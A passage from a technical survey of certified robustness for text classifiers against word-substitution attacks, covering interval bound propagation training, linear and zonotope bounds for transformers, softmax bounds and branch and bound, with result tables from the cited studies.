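Holding the box at full size while κ increased lowered the LSTM's figure by almost 19 percentage points. Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the box slowly is important. But the LSTM lost only half a point when both settings were fixed from the start (last row), so the damage may come from combining a full-size box with a rising κ. If κ starts near 0, little keeps the intervals narrow in the early epochs, and the network may end up with weights that make the full-size bound very loose by the time κ is large. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and for the CNN, fixing both settings gave the worst result. Growing the box with κ fixed gave the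 highest figure for all three networks, though a difference of one point on 1,000 reviews could easily be chance.

The best schedule also depends on the task. The artificial memory test for LSTMs succeeded only after 50 epochs of ordinary training.

### The 2019 results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues trained three networks on IMDB, each of which averages vectors over the text and passes the result through a two-layer network. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors directly, while the other two first process them, one with a CNN and the other with a bidirectional LSTM. For SNLI, they trained the decomposable attention model and a bag-of-words network that sums the word vectors of each sentence.

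The experiments compared IBP training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. They did not include adversarial training because searching for harmful variants at every training step would have taken too long.

The table shows accuracy under their genetic search attack, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. The IMDB figures come from 1,000 random test reviews and the SNLI figures from all 9,824 test pairs.

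| Network | Normal: attack | Normal: certified | Augmentation: attack | Augmentation: certified | IBP: attack | IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

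After IBP training, attack and certified accuracy differ by at most 2.3 points, so the robust accuracy of these networks is known to within that margin. On IMDB, attack accuracy is also roughly twice as high with IBP training as with data augmentation. On SNLI, the attention model does nearly as well under attack with data augmentation as with IBP training. The attacker there can change only the hypothesis, which is usually a short sentence, so a few random variants cover much more of what the attacker can do than on IMDB. The practical advantage of IBP training on SNLI is that it provides proofs of robustness.

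IBP training also changed the kind of errors that remained. Jia and colleagues examined development reviews that the IMDB CNN classified correctly until the attack altered them. Before the attack, the IBP-trained network had given the correct class more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% after normal training and 87% after data augmentation. Errors that required many small changes also almost disappeared with IBP training, and the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. One would hope for this result from a loss computed as if every word could change at once.

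### The cost in accuracy and time

The IMDB CNN classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly after normal training and 81% after IBP training. For the SNLI bag-of-words network, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as a normal one.

Overfitting doesn't explain the CNN's loss of accuracy, because the IBP-trained network reached only 86% on its training data, less than the normally trained network achieved on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

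The CNN's certified accuracy is 74.2%, which leaves about 26% of reviews uncertified. The network gets most of these wrong even without an attack, since its accuracy on unaltered reviews is about 81%. Better certification of this network could raise certified accuracy only as far as its accuracy under attack, which is less than a point higher, so any larger improvement has to come from training.

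### Why the LSTM does worse than the CNN

The LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDB is 11 points below the CNN's. Jia and colleagues conjectured that the bounds get looser along the LSTM's long computation path.

Their measurements put the trained LSTM's certified accuracy only 1.7 points below its accuracy under attack. Very loose bounds would leave a much wider gap, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. The trained LSTM makes more errors under attack than the CNN, so even exact bounds could certify no more than 64.7% of the reviews, still well behind the CNN.

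Looseness could still be responsible through its effect on training. If intervals widen at every step, the loss bound penalizes any weights that carry information over long distances, and training may discard useful features to keep the intervals narrow. The final bounds would then be tight, but the classifier would be weaker. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Jia and colleagues don't report the IBP-trained LSTM's accuracy on unaltered reviews, which would show how much it had lost. The LSTM's box also grew to full size in half as many epochs as the CNN's, so the schedule may have contributed.

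### LSTMs and transformers on short reviews

Later work with shorter texts found no such disadvantage for LSTMs. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a program that derives bounds for any network built from supported operations. They used it to train a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Both were small, with one layer and a hidden size of 64, and took inputs of at most 32 tokens. The transformer had four attention heads. Xu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from its normalisation layers, which makes the transformer easier to verify.

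They built the substitution sets with Jia and colleagues' code but let the attacker change at most six words. This limit can't tighten interval bounds in an LSTM or a transformer. Huang and colleagues' simplex needs an affine first layer. In a transformer whose first layer treats each position separately, the simplex would be looser than a box that allows every word to change.

A linear bound on the output can take account of the limit on substitutions because it has a separate term for each word. Suppose the lower bound is 1.0 for the original text, and the worst substitutes at four positions would reduce it by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The bound falls to −0.1 if all four words can change, but only to 0.3 if at most two can. Xu and colleagues find the worst choice with dynamic programming, which works through the text word by word and stores the lowest value for each number of substitutions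 so far. Since the terms are independent, subtracting the largest reductions from the original bound gives the same answer.

Computing linear bounds for every layer is slow, so for training Xu and colleagues used intervals inside the network and a linear bound only for the output. They mixed this bound with the plain IBP bound and reduced the linear bound's share to zero over the first ten epochs, while the input box grew to full size. They used IBP alone for the remaining 15 epochs. The table shows the percentage of test sentences that each network classified correctly, and the percentage certified against one and six substitutions.

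| Network | Training | Verification | Original texts | One substitution | Six substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Normal | IBP | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | IBP | IBP | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | Linear output bound, then IBP | Linear output bound | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Normal | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer | Normal | Linear bounds throughout | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
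| Transformer | IBP | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Linear output bound, then IBP | Linear output bound | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Including a bound in training matters far more than the choice of bound. For the normally trained transformer, linear bounds certify 38.7% of sentences against six substitutions, while IBP certifies almost none. After training with either bound, the figure is about 77%. The linear output bound adds 0.8 points for the transformer, which is more than the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points across five training runs. For the LSTM, it adds 0.4 points, well within a standard deviation of about 1.5.

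Xu and colleagues also trained networks with the linear output bound from start to finish, allowing for one substitution. Against one substitution, this certified 77.3% for the LSTM and 77.0% for the transformer, while networks that switched to IBP reached 79.0% and 77.3%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but keeping the tighter bound to the end brought no large benefit, even against the one-substitution attacker it was meant for.

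The LSTM and the transformer perform about equally well here, unlike the LSTM and the CNN on IMDB. This is consistent with the conjecture about long computation paths, since an LSTM reading at most 32 tokens has far fewer steps over which looseness could build up. The support is weak, though, because the two studies differ in more than text length.

The certified percentages also can't be compared across the studies. IBP covers every permitted combination of substitutions in both, but an attacker has far fewer options in a short SST-2 sentence than in an IMDB review. Huang and colleagues' word-level results come from the same sentiment collection, but their synonyms come from a different source, and Xu and colleagues could not obtain that synonym list.

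### Word vectors shaped for interval bounds

Jia and colleagues relied on the loss bound to arrange similar words in compact boxes. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the word vectors directly for this purpose. Its method, EIBC, starts from GloVe vectors and adds a two-part loss for each word.

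The first part measures the size of the word's box. In each coordinate, it takes the largest distance between the word and any of its substitutes, then adds up these distances. The second part draws random words from the vocabulary and rewards distance between them and the original word, up to a limit α.

Both parts are necessary. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed network, narrower input boxes lower an upper bound on the width of the output intervals. But training could shrink the boxes by halving every vector, and the next layer could undo this by doubling its weights. The boxes need to be small compared with the distances between unrelated words, and the second part preserves those distances. When Wang and colleagues set α too low, all words moved close together and accuracy on unaltered texts fell, while setting it too high made the boxes grow and certified accuracy fall.

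Penalising the sum of the distances over all coordinates also gave higher certified accuracy on IMDB (84.8%) than penalising only the widest coordinate (60.6%).

They tested the method on IMDB, SST-2 and YELP, a large collection of business reviews. The substitutes are again neighbours in the counter-fitted space, and the attacker can change every word. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for a CNN with three filter widths.

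| Training | IMDB | YELP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.7 | 88.7 | 69.2 |
| EIBC, then one normal epoch | 72.4 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| EIBC and IBP | 84.8 | 93.7 | 77.0 |

The second row is surprising, because the classifier above the word vectors never saw a loss bound. It trained for just one epoch, and more normal training reduced its certified accuracy. With EIBC and IBP together, Wang and colleagues needed half as many epochs as with IBP alone. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the combination also raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 74.9% to 86.1%. (The 74.9% for IBP alone is below its certified accuracy of 76.7%, which would be impossible on the same reviews. The attack used a random sample, and a difference of this size can arise by chance.)

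The rows of this table can be compared with one another, but not directly with the 2019 results, because Wang and colleagues kept words that have no counter-fitted vector, and therefore no substitutes, whereas Jia and colleagues deleted them. With these words deleted, certified accuracy on IMDB was 76.2% for IBP and 82.4% for EIBC with IBP. The gain from EIBC falls from 8.1 points to 6.2, so some of the 8.1-point gain depends on words that the attacker can't replace.

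Training settings had an equally large effect. Wang and colleagues list 67.8% as the IMDB result for Jia and colleagues' CNN and don't explain why it differs from the 74.2% in the 2019 paper. Their own implementation of IBP on that architecture reached 76.0% after they changed the learning-rate schedule, raised the final weight of the loss bound from 0.8 to 1 and kept the extra words. The SST-2 results aren't directly comparable between studies either. IBP reaches 69.2% here and about 76% for Xu and colleagues, who used different networks and vocabularies, filtered the substitutes with a language model and cut off long sentences.

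To address the objection that a defender doesn't know the attacker's synonyms, Wang and colleagues also trained on a random fraction of each word's substitutes and certified against all of them. As the fraction shrank, certified accuracy dropped quickly for IBP alone but stayed relatively stable for EIBC with normal training. The substitutes left out of training were still neighbours from the same vector space, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker with a different source of synonyms.

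None of this extends easily to large pre-trained transformers. Wang and colleagues name BERT as a limitation because bounds on attention layers are loose. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP with BERT and attributes this to interval widths that grow exponentially with depth. Its own method certifies 76.5% on IMDB with BERT, but the certificates are only probabilistic because the method uses randomised smoothing.

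### Why looser bounds can train better

Experiments with image classifiers mostly show that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, even though these bounds overestimate the worst-case loss less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared five kinds of bound on four datasets, and none of the tight ones consistently outperformed IBP.

The paper attributes this to how the loss bound responds when training changes the weights. Gradient descent relies on small steps changing the loss by small, predictable amounts, and some tight bounds violate this. For example, when the input interval [l, u] of a ReLU contains zero, a common linear method uses either 0 or x as the lower bound, whichever leaves less area between the bounds. It therefore uses x when u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. On [−1, 1.01], the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1. On [−1, 0.99], the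 lower bound is 0. A tiny change in a weight can thus move the lower limit by 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The IBP lower limit is 0 on both intervals.

The second property is sensitivity, or how irregularly the bound varies as the weights change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) treats high sensitivity as a sign of many local minima, where training can get stuck. IBP does well on both continuity and sensitivity. If discontinuity and high sensitivity are the real obstacle, smoothing the loss should make tight bounds usable, and the paper takes this approach.

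Training is another reason why IBP's looseness does less harm than one might expect. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that IBP training makes intervals propagate more tightly through the network, while training with other bounds doesn't. A comparison of bounds on a normally trained network is therefore a poor guide to how they will compare after training. The small gap between attack and certified accuracy for Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN illustrates this. However, IBP training also limits the network to functions that intervals describe well, which may explain why it underfits.

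The paradox is weaker in the available results on text. Du and colleagues obtained slightly larger certified radii for recurrent networks by training with tighter bounds, and Xu and colleagues gained a little by using tighter bounds at the start of training. Neither result shows that a tight bound is best throughout training on text.

### Where IBP-based training stands in 2026

Current methods still use IBP but no longer train on a sound bound. An attack gives a loss at or below the true worst case, and IBP gives one at or above it. A method called MTL-IBP combines them:

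α × IBP loss bound + (1 − α) × loss under attack

This resembles the 2019 objective, but uses the attacked input in place of the original one. The result may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so by itself it is not a proof of robustness. This is harmless because a sound verifier checks the network after training. Another method, SABR, first runs an attack, then propagates a small box around the point it finds instead of the full box. Both methods reduce the pressure on the network to keep all its intervals narrow.

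AD-CERT, the 2026 method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack term and leaves the IBP term as it was. They first train a teacher network on adversarial examples, then train a second network with the same architecture to give an attacked input the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original input. They prove that this matching is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. In their experiments, matching these outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features.

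Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question how much such methods have improved. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one choice of settings. A new method can then look better because its creators tuned it more carefully or chose a different trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues search for each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. Their automatic search adjusts all the settings together, including the learning rate, the schedule for growing the box and the strength of the attack.

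For most methods, they found settings that beat the published results on both measures. With every method tuned this way, recent advances were much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for large perturbations. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

The evidence in both 2026 papers comes from image classifiers, with each pixel allowed to shift by a small amount, so the papers' rankings may not hold for text. The attack term is also harder to compute for words. Image methods follow the gradient to an adversarial input, but a text method must either search over discrete substitutions at every training step or attack a continuous region around the word vectors, where most points aren't words.

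The warning about tuning seems to apply to text, given how much Wang and colleagues gained by adjusting plain IBP. In 2019, Jia and colleagues varied the final κ from 0.01 to 1 for their IMDB CNN and plotted the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered reviews and accuracy under attack. No one seems to have published similar curves for LSTMs or transformers, so it remains unclear how much of the difference between architectures is due to tuning.

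## Replacing intervals with linear bounds in transformers

A transformer stacks several blocks, which many papers call layers. Each block has an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each word separately. After each part, the block adds the part's input to its output (a residual addition) and normalises the result. IBP can carry intervals through all these steps, but in an ordinarily trained network the bounds become useless within two or three blocks. Linear bounds stay much tighter because they track how each quantity depends on the input.

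### Where a block loses precision

Interval bounds first become loose at the query-key products. Queries and keys are both affine functions of the word vectors, so a change that raises a coordinate of a query may lower the matching coordinate of a key. The four-corner rule still combines the largest values of both, even if no single input produces both.

A residual addition has the form x + f(x), and IBP adds the intervals of the two terms as if they were unrelated. Suppose f(x) = −0.5x, with x in [−1, 1]. The sum is 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but IBP returns [−1.5, 1.5]. The IBP interval after a residual addition is never narrower than the interval for x, even when the addition brings different inputs closer together, as it does here.

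Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a vector's d coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation σ. The centred value xᵢ − μ gives xᵢ a weight of 1 − 1/d and every other coordinate a weight of −1/d. If all coordinates have radius r, the affine rule gives the centred value a radius of

(1 − 1/d)r + (d − 1)r/d = 2(1 − 1/d)r

With 256 coordinates, centring therefore multiplies the width by 1.99. This factor is exact for a box, but the coordinates of a real vector vary together. If they all rise by the same amount, the mean rises with them and the centred values don't change.

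Dividing by σ can widen the intervals more. The variance is the average of the squares (xᵢ − μ)², and the lower limit of a square is 0 whenever the interval for xᵢ − μ contains zero. If this happens at every coordinate, only a small smoothing constant keeps the lower limit of σ above zero. With a constant of 0.00001, that limit is about 0.003, and the division can multiply the interval's limits by 316. The true normalised values never exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, where d is the number of coordinates. For 256 coordinates this is about 16, so a program can soundly clip the interval to [−16, 16], but that is still very wide.

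### Why stacking blocks compounds the loss

If each block widens intervals by a factor of 1,000, two blocks widen them by a factor of a million, and the input intervals have to be that much narrower to give the same output width. The factor also grows as the intervals widen, because wide intervals contain large values, which make the next block's products widen faster.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) measured certified radii for networks with one, two and three blocks. Each additional block shrank the IBP radius by a factor of 300 to 1,400.

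Methods that track dependence can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues propagated polynomial zonotopes layer by layer through a four-layer synthetic transformer. With a perturbation radius of 0.005, this certified one of their attention properties in 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and in none at layer 3. At 0.01 it certified nothing at either layer. Their remedy approximates all the earlier layers together with one linear function around the original input, but it relies on sampled error estimates, which do not prove that the bounds hold.

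### Planes for a product

A linear bound limits a quantity by a linear function of earlier quantities. In the residual example, suppose we know only that f(x) lies between −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1. Adding x gives bounds of 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, so the sum lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic would give [−1.6, 1.6].

Products need bounding planes. Let x range over [l, u] and y over [l′, u′]. Neither x − l nor y − l′ can be negative, so

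(x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′

Neither x − l nor u′ − y can be negative, which gives an upper plane in the same way:

(x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′

The two remaining combinations of limits give another plane on each side:

xy ≥ u′x + uy − uu′ and xy ≤ l′x + uy − ul′

Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also a valid upper plane, and the same holds for lower planes. Equal weights give the parallel planes used earlier for LSTM gates.

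If x = t and y = 1 − t, with t in [0, 1], both factors range over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives the product an upper bound of 1. The two upper planes reduce to xy ≤ t and xy ≤ 1 − t. Each bound reaches 1 on its own, but averaging them gives xy ≤ (t + 1 − t)/2 = 0.5 for every t. The true maximum is 0.25, at t = 0.5. Both lower planes give 0, the true minimum.

### Verification with planes and two passes

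*Robustness Verification for Transformers* built a full verification method from such planes. Later papers call the method CROWN-BaF because it extends CROWN by combining backward and forward passes. It uses the first lower plane and the first upper plane above. The paper proves that no valid plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface of the product. The second pair and every weighted average of the two pairs leave exactly the same volume, so the proof is not a reason to prefer the first pair. The choice can still matter for a particular claim, as the example with t and 1 − t shows.

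Inside an attention layer, CROWN-BaF works forward and writes the limits of every quantity as linear functions of the word vectors that the attacker can change:

1. It computes linear bounds for the queries, keys and values.
2. It bounds each product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate between planes, substitutes the linear bounds from step 1, and adds the products to get the scores.
3. It bounds the exponential of each score from above by the straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent.
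4. It adds the exponentials to get the softmax denominator, bounds the reciprocal between two lines, and multiplies it by each numerator using planes.
5. It bounds each product of an attention weight and a value between planes, and adds them.

The tangent in step 3 must stay positive so that the denominator's range excludes zero. A tangent to the exponential at d crosses zero at d − 1, so the method keeps d below the score's lower bound plus 1.

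Step 4 splits the division into a reciprocal and a product because planes for a quotient are hard to derive directly. The gap between a product and a plane is smallest at a corner of the rectangle, so checking the four corners shows whether the plane is valid. For a quotient, the smallest gap can occur in the interior, so checking the corners is not enough.

Outside attention layers, CROWN-BaF works backward from the quantity being bounded. It writes that quantity in terms of the previous layer and keeps substituting until it reaches the output of an attention layer, where it inserts the stored linear functions. Backward passes give tighter bounds because shared terms can cancel before the program replaces them with limits.

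The small network from the search for loose layers shows how forward and backward passes differ. Its margin is 0.5 + 2p − 3p, where p = x(1 − x), and the true margin is at least 0.25. IBP gave a lower limit of −2.5. The averaged planes bound p to [0, 0.5]. A forward pass bounds 2p and 3p separately and gets a lower limit of 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = −1. A backward pass first combines them into −p and gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which just fails to prove the prediction correct.

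Going backward through attention as well would be slow because every output word depends on every input word, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the text length. The combined method reduces this to linear growth. The table compares the three versions on smaller networks, where one word's vector can move within a ball. The radii are averages for the ℓ2 norm.

| Passes | Yelp radius | Yelp seconds | SST radius | SST seconds |
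|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

### Certified radii against IBP

A norm defines the size of a movement. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. A ball of radius ε contains all movements of size at most ε.

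A linear bound takes the ball's shape into account. If the bound weights two coordinates by 0.3 and 0.4, a perturbation of size ε can change its value by at most 0.4ε in the ℓ1 norm, 0.5ε in the ℓ2 norm and 0.7ε in the ℓ∞ norm. IBP encloses all three balls in the same box, so it computes the same interval for every norm.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* tested ordinarily trained networks with four attention heads and 256 coordinates per word, with the division removed from layer normalisation. For each dataset and depth, it used ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words and perturbed one word at a time. The table gives average radii, and its last column gives the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction. This distance is an upper limit on the true radius.

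| Dataset | Blocks | IBP, any norm | CROWN-BaF, ℓ1 | CROWN-BaF, ℓ2 | CROWN-BaF, ℓ∞ | Nearest harmful word, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.809 | 0.483 | 0.043 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.512 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.284 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.689 | 0.454 | 0.036 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.969 | 0.315 | 0.024 | 0.628 |
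| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.031 | 0.173 | 0.014 | 0.590 |

The linear bounds certify ℓ2 movements more than 1,500 times as large as IBP does with one block, and at least 100 million times as large with three. The linear bounds also loosen with depth. On Yelp, the certified ℓ2 radius falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, although that distance hardly changes. Some of the gap between the radius and the distance may be real fragility in the model, because an ℓ2 ball also contains harmful points that are not words.

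On SST texts of at most 16 words, when two words could be perturbed at once, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.229 for a one-block transformer and 0.083 for a three-block one.

This comparison is the least favorable case for IBP. Xu and colleagues showed on SST-2 that a small transformer trained with the IBP bound can reach nearly the same certified accuracy with intervals as with linear bounds.

A small radius also suggests that the classifier's prediction is sensitive to that word. On 100 SST sentences, the paper compared the words with the smallest and largest radii, after dividing each radius by the length of the word's vector. Each word's score was the distance of its sentiment label from neutral, with a maximum of 2. The words with the smallest radii scored 0.57 on average, and those with the largest scored 0.01. Ranking words by gradient size gave corresponding averages of 0.47 and 0.40.

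### Removing the division from layer normalisation

The same paper tested the effect of removing the division by σ. The table gives average ℓ2 results for one perturbed word.

| Dataset | Blocks | Normalisation | Accuracy (%) | CROWN-BaF radius | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | Standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.384 |
| Yelp | 1 | Without division | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | Standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.507 |
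| Yelp | 2 | Without division | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| SST | 1 | Standard | 83.0 | 0.013 | 15.630 |
| SST | 1 | Without division | 83.2 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | Standard | 82.5 | 0.003 | 15.649 |
| SST | 2 | Without division | 83.5 | 0.315 | 0.628 |

The change multiplies the certified radius by at least 25 and alters accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the standard networks, the certified radius is at most about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, so their small radii don't indicate fragility.

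Networks with no normalisation had radii similar to those of networks that centred but did not divide. For one block on Yelp, the radius with no normalisation was 0.447. Centring therefore seems to do little harm to linear bounds. It is an affine step, so terms shared by all coordinates cancel.

Most later tests of linear bounds keep this modification, so their results don't carry over to transformers with standard normalisation.

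### Zonotopes with more than one norm

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, which replaces the separate lower and upper functions with zonotopes, the same shared-symbol sets that Cert-RNN uses. With a symbol α in [−1, 1], the earlier factors t and 1 − t become 0.5 + 0.5α and 0.5 − 0.5α. Their product is

0.25 − 0.25α²

An ordinary zonotope can't represent an α² term exactly, so the program has to enclose the term and add a new error symbol. If the program treats α² as the product of two unrelated symbols, it bounds α² by [−1, 1] and the original product by [0, 0.5], the same range as the averaged planes. Bounding α² by [0, 1] instead, since a square can't be negative, gives the exact range, [0, 0.25].

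In a classical zonotope, each noise symbol ranges independently over [−1, 1], which suits boxes but not ℓ1 or ℓ2 balls. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also describe these balls by bounding the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of a group of symbols.

For softmax, DeepT uses the difference form and the sum-to-one constraint described earlier. Its certified radii were on average 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. Memory use is a concern for any zonotope method because each nonlinear step can add error symbols, which later steps must keep track of unless the program merges some of them.

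### Curved bounds on softmax

Linear bounds fit softmax poorly when scores vary a lot. Wei and colleagues replaced them with curves, using a convex function as the lower bound and a concave one as the upper bound. The region between these curves is still convex, so a standard optimisation program can search it for the worst case.

One pair of curves follows the same steps as the linear method, a sum of exponentials and then a reciprocal, but uses the function itself instead of a straight line wherever the region stays convex. A second pair comes from writing the weight as the exponential of −log(sum of exponentials) and bounding the exponential and the logarithm in turn.

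Suppose that there are two scores and that their difference ranges over [−2, 2]. The first weight then lies in [0.119, 0.881], and it is exactly 0.5 where the scores are equal. At that point, the three methods give these limits:

| Bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm of the sum | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is higher than the constant bound of 0.881, so a program that uses linear bounds should also keep the interval bounds.

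Wei and colleagues prove that this ordering always holds for two scores. For more than two, they prove it for the upper bounds, but the logarithmic lower bound is occasionally looser than the other curve. In their numerical tests, the logarithmic upper bound typically had half the average gap of the other curve. In some settings, the logarithmic lower bound's gap was smaller by a factor of three or more.

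A tighter softmax bound doesn't necessarily improve the final result much. When Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) added the logarithmic bounds to CROWN-BaF for a three-block SST network in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, the lower limit on the margin at a fixed radius improved by an average of 1.2%. The logarithmic bounds keep the dependence on the scores for later layers, unlike the exact sorting method of *Vertex-Softmax*, which returns constants.

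### Combining the two planes

Liu and colleagues improve the product planes instead. The smaller of the two upper planes is always the better limit, but which one is smaller varies over the rectangle. If P and Q are the two upper planes, then

min(P, Q) = P − ReLU(P − Q)

This function has a fold, and carrying every fold through the network would take exponential time. Existing methods for ReLU networks avoid this by replacing ReLU(z) with the lower bound αz for some α between 0 and 1. This gives a single plane, (1 − α)P + αQ. CROWN-BaF corresponds to α = 0. For x = t and y = 1 − t, α = 0.5 gives the upper limit of 0.5 found earlier.

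BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 based on the range of P − Q. It uses P if the negative part of the range is longer and Q if the positive part is longer.

The printed formula for this range can't be used to choose between the planes. If the factors have widths w and w′, it always gives [−ww′, ww′], whose negative and positive parts are equally long. Liu and colleagues still measured different radii for r-BuFFeT and CROWN-BaF, so their program may compute the range in another way or break ties in favour of Q. The rule would become useful if the program bounded P − Q through its dependence on the input.

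The other version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin. Every choice of α gives a sound bound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

Liu and colleagues tested transformers with up to six blocks and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four blocks. One word's vector could move within an ℓ1 ball, and the normalisation again left out the variance. With one block, the radii from r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT were close to those from CROWN-BaF. With six, they were up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's for r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT the largest ratio was about 2.7. The table lists the average seconds per verification task.

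| Network | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one block | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, three blocks | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| SST, six blocks | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, six blocks | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

In one example with random initial values, o-BuFFeT needed about 600 optimisation steps to overtake CROWN-BaF, and in one of the 1,400 tasks it ended with a smaller radius than CROWN-BaF. Starting from α = 0 and keeping the best bound found would prevent o-BuFFeT from doing worse than CROWN-BaF at a fixed radius. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from α = 0 as future work.

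Other methods tighten different parts of the computation. *GaLileo* (2024) derives linear bounds for functions of several variables, such as softmax, as a whole. This can avoid the gaps added by bounding the exponential, reciprocal and product one after another. Its certified radii on SST and Yelp were up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF, with similar running times. *DROWN*, by Zhang, Du and colleagues, keeps two pairs of linear bounds, based on different ReLU relaxations in earlier layers. Its certified radii on transformers were up to 4.68 times the baseline's, at about twice the running time.

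### Splitting the input range

Branch and bound can tighten any of these methods. It divides a range into parts, bounds each part, and further divides any part where the proof fails. If the proof succeeds on every part, the claim holds for the whole range.

In the example with t and 1 − t, one split at t = 0.5 is enough. On the first half, x lies in [0, 0.5] and y in [0.5, 1]. The second upper plane becomes 0.5t + 0.5(1 − t) − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the exact maximum, and by symmetry the same bound holds on the other half. The small network's margin is then at least 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the proof that narrowly failed before now succeeds. Interval arithmetic with the same split still gives the product an upper limit of 0.5.

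Branch and bound began with ReLU networks, where splitting at zero leaves a linear function on each side. GenBaB, a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues, extends it to general nonlinear functions. A product usually stays curved after a split, so splitting reduces the error without eliminating it. The gap between the averaged lower and upper planes is half the product of the widths of the two factors' intervals, so halving both widths divides the gap by four.

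The number of possible splits is the main obstacle. An attention head that compares 32 words in 64 coordinates computes 65,536 query-key products. Splitting just 20 of the factors once each creates about a million regions, so a practical program has to choose the few splits that help most.

### Precision, memory and time

IBP stores two numbers for each quantity. Storing a pair of linear functions instead takes 514 numbers if one word of 256 coordinates is uncertain, and 16,386 if all 32 words in a text are uncertain.

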